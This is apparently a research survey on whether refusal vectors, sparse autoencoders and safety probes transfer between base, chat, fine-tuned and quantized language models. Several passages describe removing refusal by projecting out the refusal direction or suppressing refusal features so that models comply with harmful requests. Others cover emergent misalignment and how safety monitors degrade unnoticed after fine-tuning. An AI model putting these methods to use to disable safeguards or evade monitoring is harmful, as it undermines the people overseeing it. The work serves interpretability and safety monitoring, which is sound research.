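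Another possibility is that the base vectors were too short, since Du and colleagues added each one at its original length. Removing refusal by projection doesn't depend on a vector's length, and it also transferred poorly in Llama and Gemma but much better in Qwen. Length alone might therefore explain the weak result only in Qwen.

The 85 percent result for the supervised model is surprising because the same vector produced only 59 percent refusals in the base model it came from. Du and colleagues suggest that the supervised model has a stronger tendency to refuse, so it needs less steering. They also suggest that later preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, reduced that tendency in the instruct model. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because the two descendants also differed in developer and training data.

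### From the assistant back to the base model

Safety directions transfer better from an assistant to its base model than the other way around. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) first showed in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* that models already refuse some harmful requests before post-training. Given 100 harmful requests, three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused 48 percent on average, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. Both groups refused only about 3 percent of harmless requests.

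They then computed refusal vectors from 32 pairs of instructions and added them to the base models. In Qwen and Gemma, vectors from either the base or the chat version raised the refusal rate for harmful requests above 88 percent. The vectors also made the base models refuse harmless requests. The base models' later layers could therefore already turn the assistant's vector into a refusal.

These base models may have learned from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining text. Qwen and Gemma both appeared after ChatGPT, and their developers have not published the full training data. LLaMA 1, which was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT's release, still refused about half of the harmful requests. Vectors from both the base and fine-tuned versions increased its refusals, but the base vector often made it claim that it did not understand or could not help. Kissane and colleagues concluded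 that post-training mainly strengthened an existing refusal mechanism in Qwen and Gemma, and may have created different ones in LLaMA 1.

The prompt also affects how often a base model refuses. Kissane and colleagues later reported that Pythia 12B, trained on the Pile, a public dataset, refused 13 percent of harmful requests after a minimal prompt with "User" and "Assistant" labels. When the prompt described a helpful AI assistant, the model refused all of them, though many of the refusals were claims of incompetence.

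Kissane and colleagues say that post-training strengthened the existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma, while Du and colleagues say that it changed the refusal direction. A toy example shows how these apparently conflicting claims could both be right. Suppose that in both the base model and the assistant, the later layers turn the first coordinate into a refusal, while the second coordinate records that the topic is harmful. In the base model, harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly in topic, so the difference of means is (1, 4). Post-training teaches the model to produce a strong refusal signal, so the difference becomes (8, 1). The cosine between these vectors is 0.36.

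Adding the assistant's vector to the base model raises the refusal coordinate by 8, but adding the base vector to the assistant raises it by only 1. If a supervised fine-tuned model needs an increase of 1 to refuse and an instruct model needs 5, the base vector works in the supervised model but not the instruct model. Multiplying the base vector by 5 would raise the refusal coordinate enough, but it would also add 20 to the topic coordinate, which might disrupt the answer. This explanation fits the results but is still a conjecture. Testing the base vector at several strengths would help check it.

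Factual knowledge shows the opposite asymmetry. Du and colleagues took the activation at one layer and token while a model read a true statement, and inserted it at the same place while another model read a matching false one. The transfer counted as successful if the second model then called the false statement true. Transfers from base models to their descendants almost always succeeded, but the reverse often failed. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model cannot use.

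### Why the Llama 2 vectors transferred

Panickssery and colleagues' results suggest that a refusal vector can transfer from base model to assistant, while Du and colleagues' results show that it often does not. Their experiments differ in several ways, and one important difference is probably the kind of contrast used to produce the vectors.

In the multiple-choice pairs, the question and both options stay the same and only the chosen letter changes, so the resulting vector reflects the difference between selecting refusal and selecting compliance. A base model can represent what the options mean without tending to refuse. In Du's experiment, the two sets of prompts ask for different things, so the vector reflects everything the model represents differently about harmful and harmless requests. A base model that seldom refuses may represent the harmful topic clearly but produce little of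 the signal that leads to refusal.

Work on hazardous-knowledge tests indirectly supports this explanation. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They measured the cosine between each prompt's activation and the model's refusal direction at layer 11, which Du and colleagues had also used.

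| Prompts | Cosine with refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests, for reference | about 0.34 |
| Hazardous questions that the model mostly refuses, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple-choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless prompts | about 0.03 |

Even questions that the model usually refused barely activated the refusal direction when they were posed as multiple choice. The instruction to answer with a letter had more influence than the options themselves. Disabling the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to choosing a letter raised the probability of a refusal-like first word from about 0.008 to 0.05. Disabling random heads from the same layers had little effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, at least in Llama. The results for Qwen3-8B were weaker and noisier.

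Epifantsev and colleagues measured activations before the model answered, while Panickssery and colleagues recorded them at the answer letter. Epifantsev and colleagues also did not build a steering vector from pairs of answers. Their results show that the format matters, but not that it caused the Llama 2 vectors to transfer.

The effect of steering also depends on how refusal is measured. In the 13B version of Llama 2 Chat, subtracting the model's own refusal vector lowered the average probability of the refusing option from 0.78 to 0.56, and adding it raised the probability to 0.86. But in the 7B version, the model's own vector hardly changed refusal in open-ended answers. On GPT-4's ratings of refusal from 1 to 10, the average was 4.62 both without steering and with the vector added, and 4.60 with it subtracted. Adding the corrigibility vector, by comparison, raised the rating for corrigibility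 from 2.82 to 4.70. Panickssery and colleagues say that steering changed all seven behaviours in open-ended answers, so a larger multiplier may have more effect on refusal.

At the strength in that table, a base model's refusal vector could match the chat model's own on multiple-choice questions and still fail a test like Du's, because the chat model's own vector might fail it too. Du's measure could also miss a vector that makes the model refuse in an unusual way, because it counts standard phrases at the start of an answer. This is a reasonable concern, given the incompetence claims in LLaMA 1 and the different refusal styles that Joad and colleagues found.

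The choice of layer explains less of the failure. Llama 2 7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 32 layers, and Du and colleagues' layer 11 is within the range where the earlier vectors transferred. The models differ in other respects, so the same layer may function differently in each, but there is no obvious mismatch. The token position may matter more, since the multiple-choice vectors all come from the answer letter.

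It is also unclear whether Llama 2 Chat had less post-training in any relevant sense. Its developers had already trained it for safety with human feedback, so the successful transfer did not depend on the assistant being lightly trained. The contrast between Du's two Llama descendants suggests that the training recipe matters, but does not show which part.

A direct test would use one base model and its assistant. Researchers would compute multiple-choice and harmful-versus-harmless vectors from the base model at the same layers, copy each into the assistant at several strengths, and measure letter choices and open-ended refusals. They would also test the assistant's own vectors in every condition, because a copied vector is unlikely to work where the assistant's own vector fails.

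### How post-training creates a refusal direction

Checkpoints from successive stages of one model's training show more clearly when the refusal direction appears. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared five public checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, the supervised fine-tuned model, the model after preference training, and two models from the reinforcement learning that followed. The base model rarely refused, and Arditi's method found no direction in it with a noticeable effect on refusal. The supervised fine-tuned model had a direction that did affect refusal, and this direction stayed closely aligned with the final model's through the remaining stages.

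In the small model Labunets studied, the refusal direction changed most during supervised fine-tuning. That fits the close match between Tülu 3 SFT and Llama's instruct model, where vectors from one worked in the other. It also suggests that preference training need not rotate the refusal direction much, although it could still change how strongly the model responds to the same amount of steering. However, Labunets studied only one model and compared the directions without copying them between checkpoints. Further fine-tuning can also move the refusal direction again, as a later section describes.

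Labunets also offers an explanation for how supervised training creates the direction. During training, a model compares its predicted next token with the one in the example answer. For a harmful prompt $i$ whose example refusal begins with token $r$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the final activation is

$$g_i = W p_i - w_r$$

Here $p_i$ is the vector of the model's next-token probabilities, the columns of $W$ are the tokens' output vectors, and $w_r$ is the column for $r$. Training reduces the loss by moving activations roughly against this gradient, and so towards $w_r$. If most example refusals begin with "I'm sorry", training moves the activations for many different harmful prompts in a similar direction.

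Labunets tested whether repeated opening words in refusals could account for the refusal direction in the final OLMo model. The test took small training steps on refusals and recorded how the activations changed. At layer 7, the main axis of those changes had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. The match is moderate, so repeated opening words may account for part of the direction but probably not all of it. If repeated wording does contribute, a base model trained on few refusals, or on refusals worded in many different ways, would be unlikely to develop the same direction as an assistant.

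The post-training method also affects the refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B: one on example answers, one on answers that began with reasoning about whether the request was safe, and one on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three families, the refusal direction of every trained version moved away from the base model's, and the three versions' directions also diverged from one another.

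The directions from ordinary examples and preference training stayed closer to each other than either did to the direction from reasoning examples. In Gemma's later layers, for instance, the cosine between the first two fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. When the researchers recomputed each direction from random samples of the prompts, the resulting versions mostly had cosines above 0.9 with one another, so sampling error is unlikely to explain all of the differences. Sampling error was a larger concern in Qwen's early and middle layers, where those cosines fell to between 0.7 and 0.8.

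In Llama and Qwen, ordinary and preference training produced a gap between activations for harmful and harmless prompts that, relative to the activations' overall length, was largest in the middle layers. After training on reasoning examples, the gap grew gradually through the network. One possible reason is that when a model reasons before answering, whether it will refuse is not yet settled at the end of the prompt. If so, an operator might need to compute and add refusal vectors at tokens within the written reasoning.

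A vector's effect also depends on the layers where it is added. In the Gemma version trained on reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues added the model's own refusal vector at layers 22 to 26, which lowered the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded from 36.0 to 17.2 percent. Adding it at five later layers lowered the share only from 38.0 to 32.8 percent, even though they had chosen those layers for their large causal effect on refusal. A copied vector could therefore appear to fail only because it was added in layers that are too late.

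Nguyen and colleagues compared cosines between models but did not copy steering vectors from one to another. Given what Joad and colleagues found, we can't conclude from the lower cosines alone that a base model's vector would fail in a reasoning model. The probes Tsatsos copied into distilled reasoning models still worked, but a copied steering vector might not.

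## Sparse autoencoders carried from base models to fine-tuned ones

An engineer can compute a new steering vector from a few hundred prompts, but training a sparse autoencoder takes far more work. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, using 4 to 16 billion tokens of text for each. The project used over 20 percent of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. Most of these autoencoders were trained on base models. Reusing them on chat models and other descendants would save a great deal of money. Because the widths match, this doesn't require a learned map like the one Chen and colleagues fitted between models of different sizes.

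### Two scores for a copied autoencoder

An autoencoder rebuilds an activation $h$ from the directions in its dictionary:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + b_d$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $f_j$ is its strength, which is zero for almost all features. Galichin's team, discussed below, used dictionaries of 65,536 features with 100 active at each token. Because so few features can be active at once, training favours directions that each account for a lot of the activation, and many of these match recognizable concepts such as Python code. An operator can read $f_j$ like a probe's score, or add $d_j$ to the activations as a steering vector.

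Two scores measure how well a copied autoencoder works. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained, which compares the autoencoder's error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The second is the added prediction loss, which is how much worse the model predicts the next token when $\hat{h}$ replaces $h$ while it runs.

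Suppose an autoencoder leaves 30 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, all of it in directions that later layers don't use. The model still predicts text as well as before. If the autoencoder leaves only 1 percent unexplained, but in a direction the model uses to choose between common words, the prediction loss may rise sharply.

Many papers report the added loss as a percentage "recovered" relative to setting the activations to zero, which makes results look better than they are. In Mistral-7B's chat model, zeroing a middle layer raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so an autoencoder that added 0.43 would count as recovering 95 percent.

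### From base model to chat model

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), who also found refusals in base models, ran the first broad test of reusing base-model autoencoders on chat models. In *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, they trained one autoencoder on a middle layer of each base model and another on the same layer of its chat version, both on web text. The table shows how each autoencoder performed on the chat model's activations for web text.

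| Chat model | Unexplained variance, chat-trained | Unexplained variance, base-trained | Added loss, chat-trained | Added loss, base-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 24% | 41% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Gemma v1 2B | 21% | about 1,600% | 0.06 | 6.99 |

In Mistral, the autoencoder copied from the base model did almost as well as the chat model's own. In Qwen, the copied autoencoder left much more variance unexplained than the chat model's own but harmed prediction less.

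Autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma v1 failed on the chat version, with an error 16 times that of always guessing the average. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the two versions' weights. A student project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, also found that autoencoders worked markedly worse when moved from Gemma 2B to a version fine-tuned for coding, but reasonably well when moved from Mistral-7B to a mathematics version.

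The table excludes activations with unusually large norms, which are less than 1 percent of the total. In Mistral's chat model, almost all of these came from start-of-text markers and newlines. When Kissane and colleagues included them, the copied autoencoder's unexplained variance rose from 39 to 68 percent, although its added loss rose only to 0.14. Training it further on the chat model's activations lowered the unexplained variance to 35 percent and the added loss to 0.11. This took 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for the original training.

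Lieberum and colleagues tested transfer on 1,024 responses written by the Gemma 2 9B chat model itself. The base-trained autoencoders added almost as little loss as chat-trained ones but left more variance unexplained. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and also adds some new, chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, missing these new features would increase unexplained variance but hardly affect the loss. A feature that matters only for harmful requests could easily be among them, because such requests are rare in ordinary conversations.

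### Changed features or changed text

A chat model differs from its base model and also processes different text. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) measured these two effects separately in six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. When a base model processed conversations instead of web text, the variance its autoencoder left unexplained rose by about 5 percent. Switching to the chat model's activations on the same conversations added another 2 to 3 percent, so the change of text had a larger effect than the change of model. Neither change caused much degradation in Qwen, perhaps because its base models had already been trained on many conversations.

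Galichin and colleagues then looked at tokens where the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the layer. At these tokens, the autoencoder's error was 30 to 70 percent of the error from using the base model's activation in place of the chat model's. Yet the two activations shared only 10 to 50 percent of their active features. They conclude that fine-tuning does more to change when existing features activate than to create new ones.

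The overlap is hard to interpret on its own because a large dictionary contains many similar directions, and a small change in the activation can swap one for another without changing the meaning. Adding noise of the same size to the base model's activations would provide a useful comparison.

### Whether the dictionary contains refusal

A sparse autoencoder can score well on average and still lack the feature a safety team needs. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), a follow-up from Kissane's group, compared two autoencoders for the same chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one trained on web text and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. On conversations, the web-trained autoencoder explained 75 percent of the variance and the chat-trained one explained 81 percent.

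The difference was much larger for refusal. A single feature from the chat-trained autoencoder reconstructed the refusal direction better than 32 features from the web-trained one. That feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. Projecting it out of the activations prevented refusals slightly more effectively than projecting out the refusal direction itself. The best feature from the web-trained autoencoder responded to harmful words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared, and removing it worked less well.

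The researchers suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for any of the autoencoder's roughly 32,000 features to represent them. They also found that an autoencoder trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. The training text mattered more than the choice of model, as it did in Galichin's experiment. A developer could therefore train an autoencoder on a base model but include many conversations in the training text.

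Newer work on synthetic data also suggests that sparse autoencoders tend to miss rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several designs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features. In one test, three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features; the BatchTopK design found three. When some features were more common than others, the autoencoders recovered almost only the common ones. Real activations may be easier or harder than synthetic ones, but the result shows that high explained variance doesn't prove a dictionary holds the right features.

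Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well base-trained autoencoders preserve the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They took Gemma Scope's autoencoders for five layers and trained copies of them further on LMSYS conversations. They then passed activations for harmful and harmless prompts through each version and compared the reconstructed refusal direction with the original. The cosine similarity was 0.86 for the base-trained autoencoder and 0.98 for the one with chat training.

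By the arithmetic for copied directions, projecting out a direction with cosine 0.86 leaves 26 percent of the true component, compared with 4 percent at 0.98. At layer 15, the base-trained autoencoder also added 0.146 to the loss on the model's own answers, while the chat-trained one added 0.022, although the recovered percentages were 98 and 100. Yeo and colleagues considered the difference unimportant for finding features that cause refusal. They found such features with the base-trained autoencoder, and making the strengths of about 20 of them negative led the model to comply with harmful requests.

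Galichin and colleagues obtained a much lower cosine of 0.51 in the same chat model because they allowed only 64 features, chosen for being more active on harmful prompts. The resulting partial direction lacked three quarters of the full direction's squared length, yet projecting it out lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 percent, as projecting out the full direction did. Adding the partial direction to harmless prompts caused refusals only about half the time. Features chosen from the base model's activations worked poorly in both tests, and only 5 of those 64 were also among the chat model's 64. These results support the idea that the chat model uses old features in new situations, but the missing part of the direction could include new features as well.

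### Finding the cause of emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the GPT-4o base model's activations on pretraining documents.

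The researchers fine-tuned post-trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples of incorrect advice or insecure code. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most. They then steered with each of these features and narrowed the list to ten that strongly affected misalignment.

The most influential feature activated on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its average strength also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

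This feature could serve as an early warning of misalignment. It was already substantially stronger when 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers began to appear at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code.

The base-trained dictionary worked well here for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. The harmful persona was already common enough in pretraining text to have a feature, and the fine-tuning was brief. Wang and colleagues also knew which behaviour they were looking for, though the toxic persona feature ranked among the top 100 when they looked for changes using only the fine-tuning data. They expect longer post-training may require other tools, such as crosscoders.

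### Crosscoders and features that only look new

Training a separate autoencoder on each model and looking for features that appear only in the chat model's dictionary does not work, because training is too unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30 percent of features matched between runs.

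A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for both models. It reads the base and chat activations for the same text together and computes a single set of feature strengths. Each feature then has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

$$\hat{h}_B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{B} + b^B, \qquad \hat{h}_C = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{C} + b^C$$

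If a feature exists only in the chat model, its base direction $d_j^B$ should shrink to length zero. Lindsey and colleagues used the lengths of each feature's base and chat directions to classify it as base-only, shared or chat-only.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many features can look chat-only when they exist in both models. The cause is the penalty that keeps the features sparse:

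$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{B} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{C} \rVert \right)$$

The penalty grows in proportion to decoder length, so it can erase a weak feature. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 10 to the chat model's activation and one of length 1 to the base model's. With feature strength fixed at 1, the best decoder length $a$ for a true length $c$ minimizes $(c-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which gives $a = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. At $\lambda = 4$, the chat decoder vector has length 8 and the base one has length 0. The feature then looks unique to the chat model, though the base model has it too. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

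The penalty can also split a shared concept into two features, a problem called latent decoupling. A shared feature with one direction of length 1 for each model incurs the same penalty as a chat-only feature and a base-only feature together, if each has one direction of length 1. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the correct description. A trained crosscoder contained such pairs, with identical directions.

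To detect these mistakes, they asked how well a supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations if one simply rescaled it:

$$\beta_j^{B} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{C} - h_B(x_i) \rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{B}}{\beta_j^{C}}$$

A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. The test detects shrinkage when applied to the crosscoder's reconstruction error and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed the test.

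The correction replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of text. Direction lengths are no longer penalized, and splitting a concept takes up two of those places instead of one. Most of the features marked as chat-only in this version passed the test. They included several refusal features with different triggers and one that responded when a user stated something false.

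Minder and colleagues then added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's. Early in the answer, the more chat-specific half of the corrected crosscoder's top 3,176 features closed 50 percent of this gap, while the other half closed 6 percent. Using every feature closed 78 percent early on and 59 percent over the full answer. But over the full answer, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did, so the crosscoder still missed much of what fine-tuning changed.

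About 40 percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. An autoencoder trained on plain web text never encounters these markers. Yeo and colleagues found that the refusal features were most active on the same markers, so an autoencoder trained on the base model may be least reliable at the tokens that matter most for refusal.

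A crosscoder uses one set of activation strengths for both models, so it cannot be used to distinguish a chat-only feature that is a new concept from one that is an old concept now activating on different text. Galichin's drifting features could therefore appear as new in a crosscoder.

### Compressed models

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half of the weights in Gemma 2 2B's attention and feed-forward layers. They compared Gemma Scope's original autoencoder with one trained from scratch on the pruned model.

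| Residual stream, layer 12 | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Loss with the autoencoder (3.125 without) | 3.234 | 3.297 |

The original explained slightly less variance but added less loss. Setting a quarter of its own weights to zero barely changed either score. Gupte and colleagues did not test safety features, and they left quantized models to future work. Lieberum and colleagues found that running both Gemma 2 and its autoencoders with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers made a negligible difference to the loss, but quantization to eight or four bits is a much larger change.

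### When good reconstruction is enough

An autoencoder trained on the base model is good enough to suggest explanations that an operator can test. If a feature becomes more active after fine-tuning, the operator can steer with it to see whether it affects the behaviour, as OpenAI did. An incomplete dictionary may miss some causes, but the causes that pass this test are still valid.

A sparse autoencoder carried over from the base model is not enough to show that a fine-tuned model has learned nothing dangerous. A new behaviour may use a direction missing from the autoencoder's dictionary, in which case no feature would respond to it. An operator who edits the model by replacing its activations with reconstructions also deletes everything the autoencoder missed. It is safer to change only the chosen feature and add the reconstruction error $h - \hat{h}$ back in.

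An operator with labelled prompts can look for the gap by training a probe on the reconstruction error. If the probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the dictionary has missed some of the relevant information. Training the dictionary further on a few million tokens of the recipient's activations may be enough to fix this, provided the text includes conversations, harmful requests and the chat markers.

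## Safety probes after further fine-tuning or quantization

A copied probe can stop working without an operator noticing, because it still produces scores. Duan measured how often this happens after common updates to deployed models, and found that quantization rarely harmed a probe, while fine-tuning often did.

### Quantization and low-rank fine-tuning

The donors were the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Duan built four monitors for each model. One detects harmful requests, one detects personal information such as names and account details, and one separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations. The fourth, called refusal-compliance, separates unsafe prompts from safe prompts that resemble them. Each monitor had up to 1,000 examples, 70 percent of them for training. Duan trained five probes on different samples of the training data at each of six layers, from layer 4 to layer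 24.

The twelve updates were five forms of quantization (three available only for Qwen), three rank-16 LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and a QLoRA adapter trained for safety. One LoRA adapter was trained to follow general instructions, one to refuse unsafe requests, and one to rewrite text without personal information. This gives 21 updated models and 2,520 cells, where a cell is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe.

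Duan set two criteria for failure before the full run. A probe has a large drop if its AUC falls by at least 0.05, and it is unusable if its final AUC is below 0.70. All the donor probes started with an AUC of 0.75 or higher.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
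| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, folded into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Of the 840 quantization cells, 1.9 percent had a large drop. With any threshold for a large drop between 0.03 and 0.07, fewer than 7 percent of quantization cells had one, compared with more than 35 percent in each fine-tuning group. Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning can freely shift the activations.

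The confidence intervals, such as 40 to 47 percent for large drops after LoRA, understate the uncertainty about a new adapter because they treat the cells as independent. The fine-tuning cells come from only eight separately trained adapters, four per model, and the five probes at each layer share most of their training data. When Duan retrained the safety adapter with three random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, which is sizeable compared with a typical loss of 0.037.

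QLoRA did the most damage, especially in the middle layers, even though four-bit quantization alone did very little. Duan concludes that quantization becomes riskier when combined with adaptation. That may be right, but the QLoRA row contains only a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training, so some of the difference could come from the training data.

### Differences between monitors

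The same updates affected the four monitors very differently. In the next table, quantization cells make up a third of each monitor's total. Recall is the share of positive examples that the probe correctly flags, measured here at a false-positive rate of 1 or 5 percent.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives | Large drops | Unusable |
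|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points | 7.9% | 0% |

The overall rate understates the risk that fine-tuning poses to privacy probes. These probes had 360 large drops, and quantization caused only 16 across all four monitors, so at least 344 of the 420 fine-tuning cells for privacy (82 percent) must have had a large drop.

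Duan suggests two reasons for this fragility. First, the privacy monitor detects specific details in otherwise similar text, and these details may lie along low-variance directions that training easily shifts. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained the model on this kind of text. The privacy probes also started closest to the 0.70 cutoff, which helps explain why so many became unusable.

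AUC can hide losses that matter in deployment. An operator who screens ordinary traffic can tolerate few false alarms, so recall at a low false-positive rate is often more relevant. The high-stakes probes lost only 0.014 of AUC at the median but 11.7 points of recall at 1 percent false positives. These recall figures are noisy because a balanced test set of 300 prompts has 150 negatives, so a 1 percent false-positive rate corresponds to only one or two prompts.

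Monitors applied to the model's response may be more fragile than Duan's probes, which are applied to the prompt. In a small comparison of 12 cells, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on the response and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

Fine-tuning sometimes degrades probes less than this. Tsatsos's copied harmfulness probes lost about 0.01 after distillation, less than half the median loss Duan reported for harmfulness.

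### Repairing a probe without labels

Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells, and these recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. So the old probes had failed mostly because the activations had drifted, not because the information had been erased. If the activations have only drifted, an operator may be able to map them back without labelled data. Duan fitted a map $A$ on unlabelled prompts to predict the original model's activations from the updated model's, then applied the old probe to the mapped activations.

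With $h'(x)$ for the updated model's activation, the repaired score is

$$w \cdot A h'(x) + b = (A^\top w) \cdot h'(x) + b$$

The operator can compute the new weights $A^\top w$ on the right-hand side once, then run the repaired probe with no extra computation. The operator needs to have kept the original model, because fitting the map requires running both models.

Suppose fine-tuning swaps the two coordinates in the toy model. The harmful average moves from (4, 1) to (1, 4), and the old probe now gives the harmful and harmless averages the same score, −1.5. A map fitted on paired activations swaps the coordinates back, so the harmful average scores 1.5 again.

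Duan tested the repair in 216 cells covering three updates, fitting the maps on prompts kept separate from the test prompts. In 105 cells, the probe had not degraded enough to need repair. In the other 111, the map was always sufficient, so Duan never had to recalibrate the scores, train on a few labels or retrain fully. Of the repaired cells, 51 were for privacy (out of 54), 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high-stakes and 9 for refusal-compliance.

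A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. This was a generous definition, because a harmfulness probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80 would meet the second condition without any repair. The restored AUCs are better evidence that the repairs worked. The best label-free maps brought privacy probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally.

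Two controls tested whether an arbitrary map would have helped. One replaced $A$ with a random rotation, and the other paired each updated activation with the original activation for a different prompt. Both made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on matching activations for the same prompt.

These results cover two models with at most 7 billion parameters and fine-tuning by low-rank adapters only. Full fine-tuning might move activations in ways that a linear map cannot undo. The high-stakes monitor is synthetic, built from matched templates, so its failure rate may not carry over to real conversations. Excluding that monitor raises the rate of large drops to 48 percent for LoRA and 59 percent for QLoRA. A later section covers Duan's attempt to predict which probes would fail before testing them.

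### Probes built on anchors

Duan's repair needs a new map after every update. Bakker and Louizos's anchored probes are meant to avoid this. They describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs.

Bakker and Louizos first tested probes across independently trained models. For safety monitoring, six models answered the same prompts, and a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. A probe trained on one model then predicted the labels for another. To choose a probe for a given model, the researchers picked the one that had transferred best to the other models for which they had labels.

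| Prompts | Same model | Another of the six | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |

The first two columns of results are encouraging, because ordinary probes copied between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance even though the models have the same width. But probes transferred poorly to two of the three outside models. The BeaverTails figures for the outside models are very uncertain, since those models gave unsafe answers to only 1 to 5 percent of the prompts. Performance also fell when the prompts changed along with the model. A probe trained on BeaverTails reached an AUC of only 0.651 when applied to a new model and tested on Toxic-chat.

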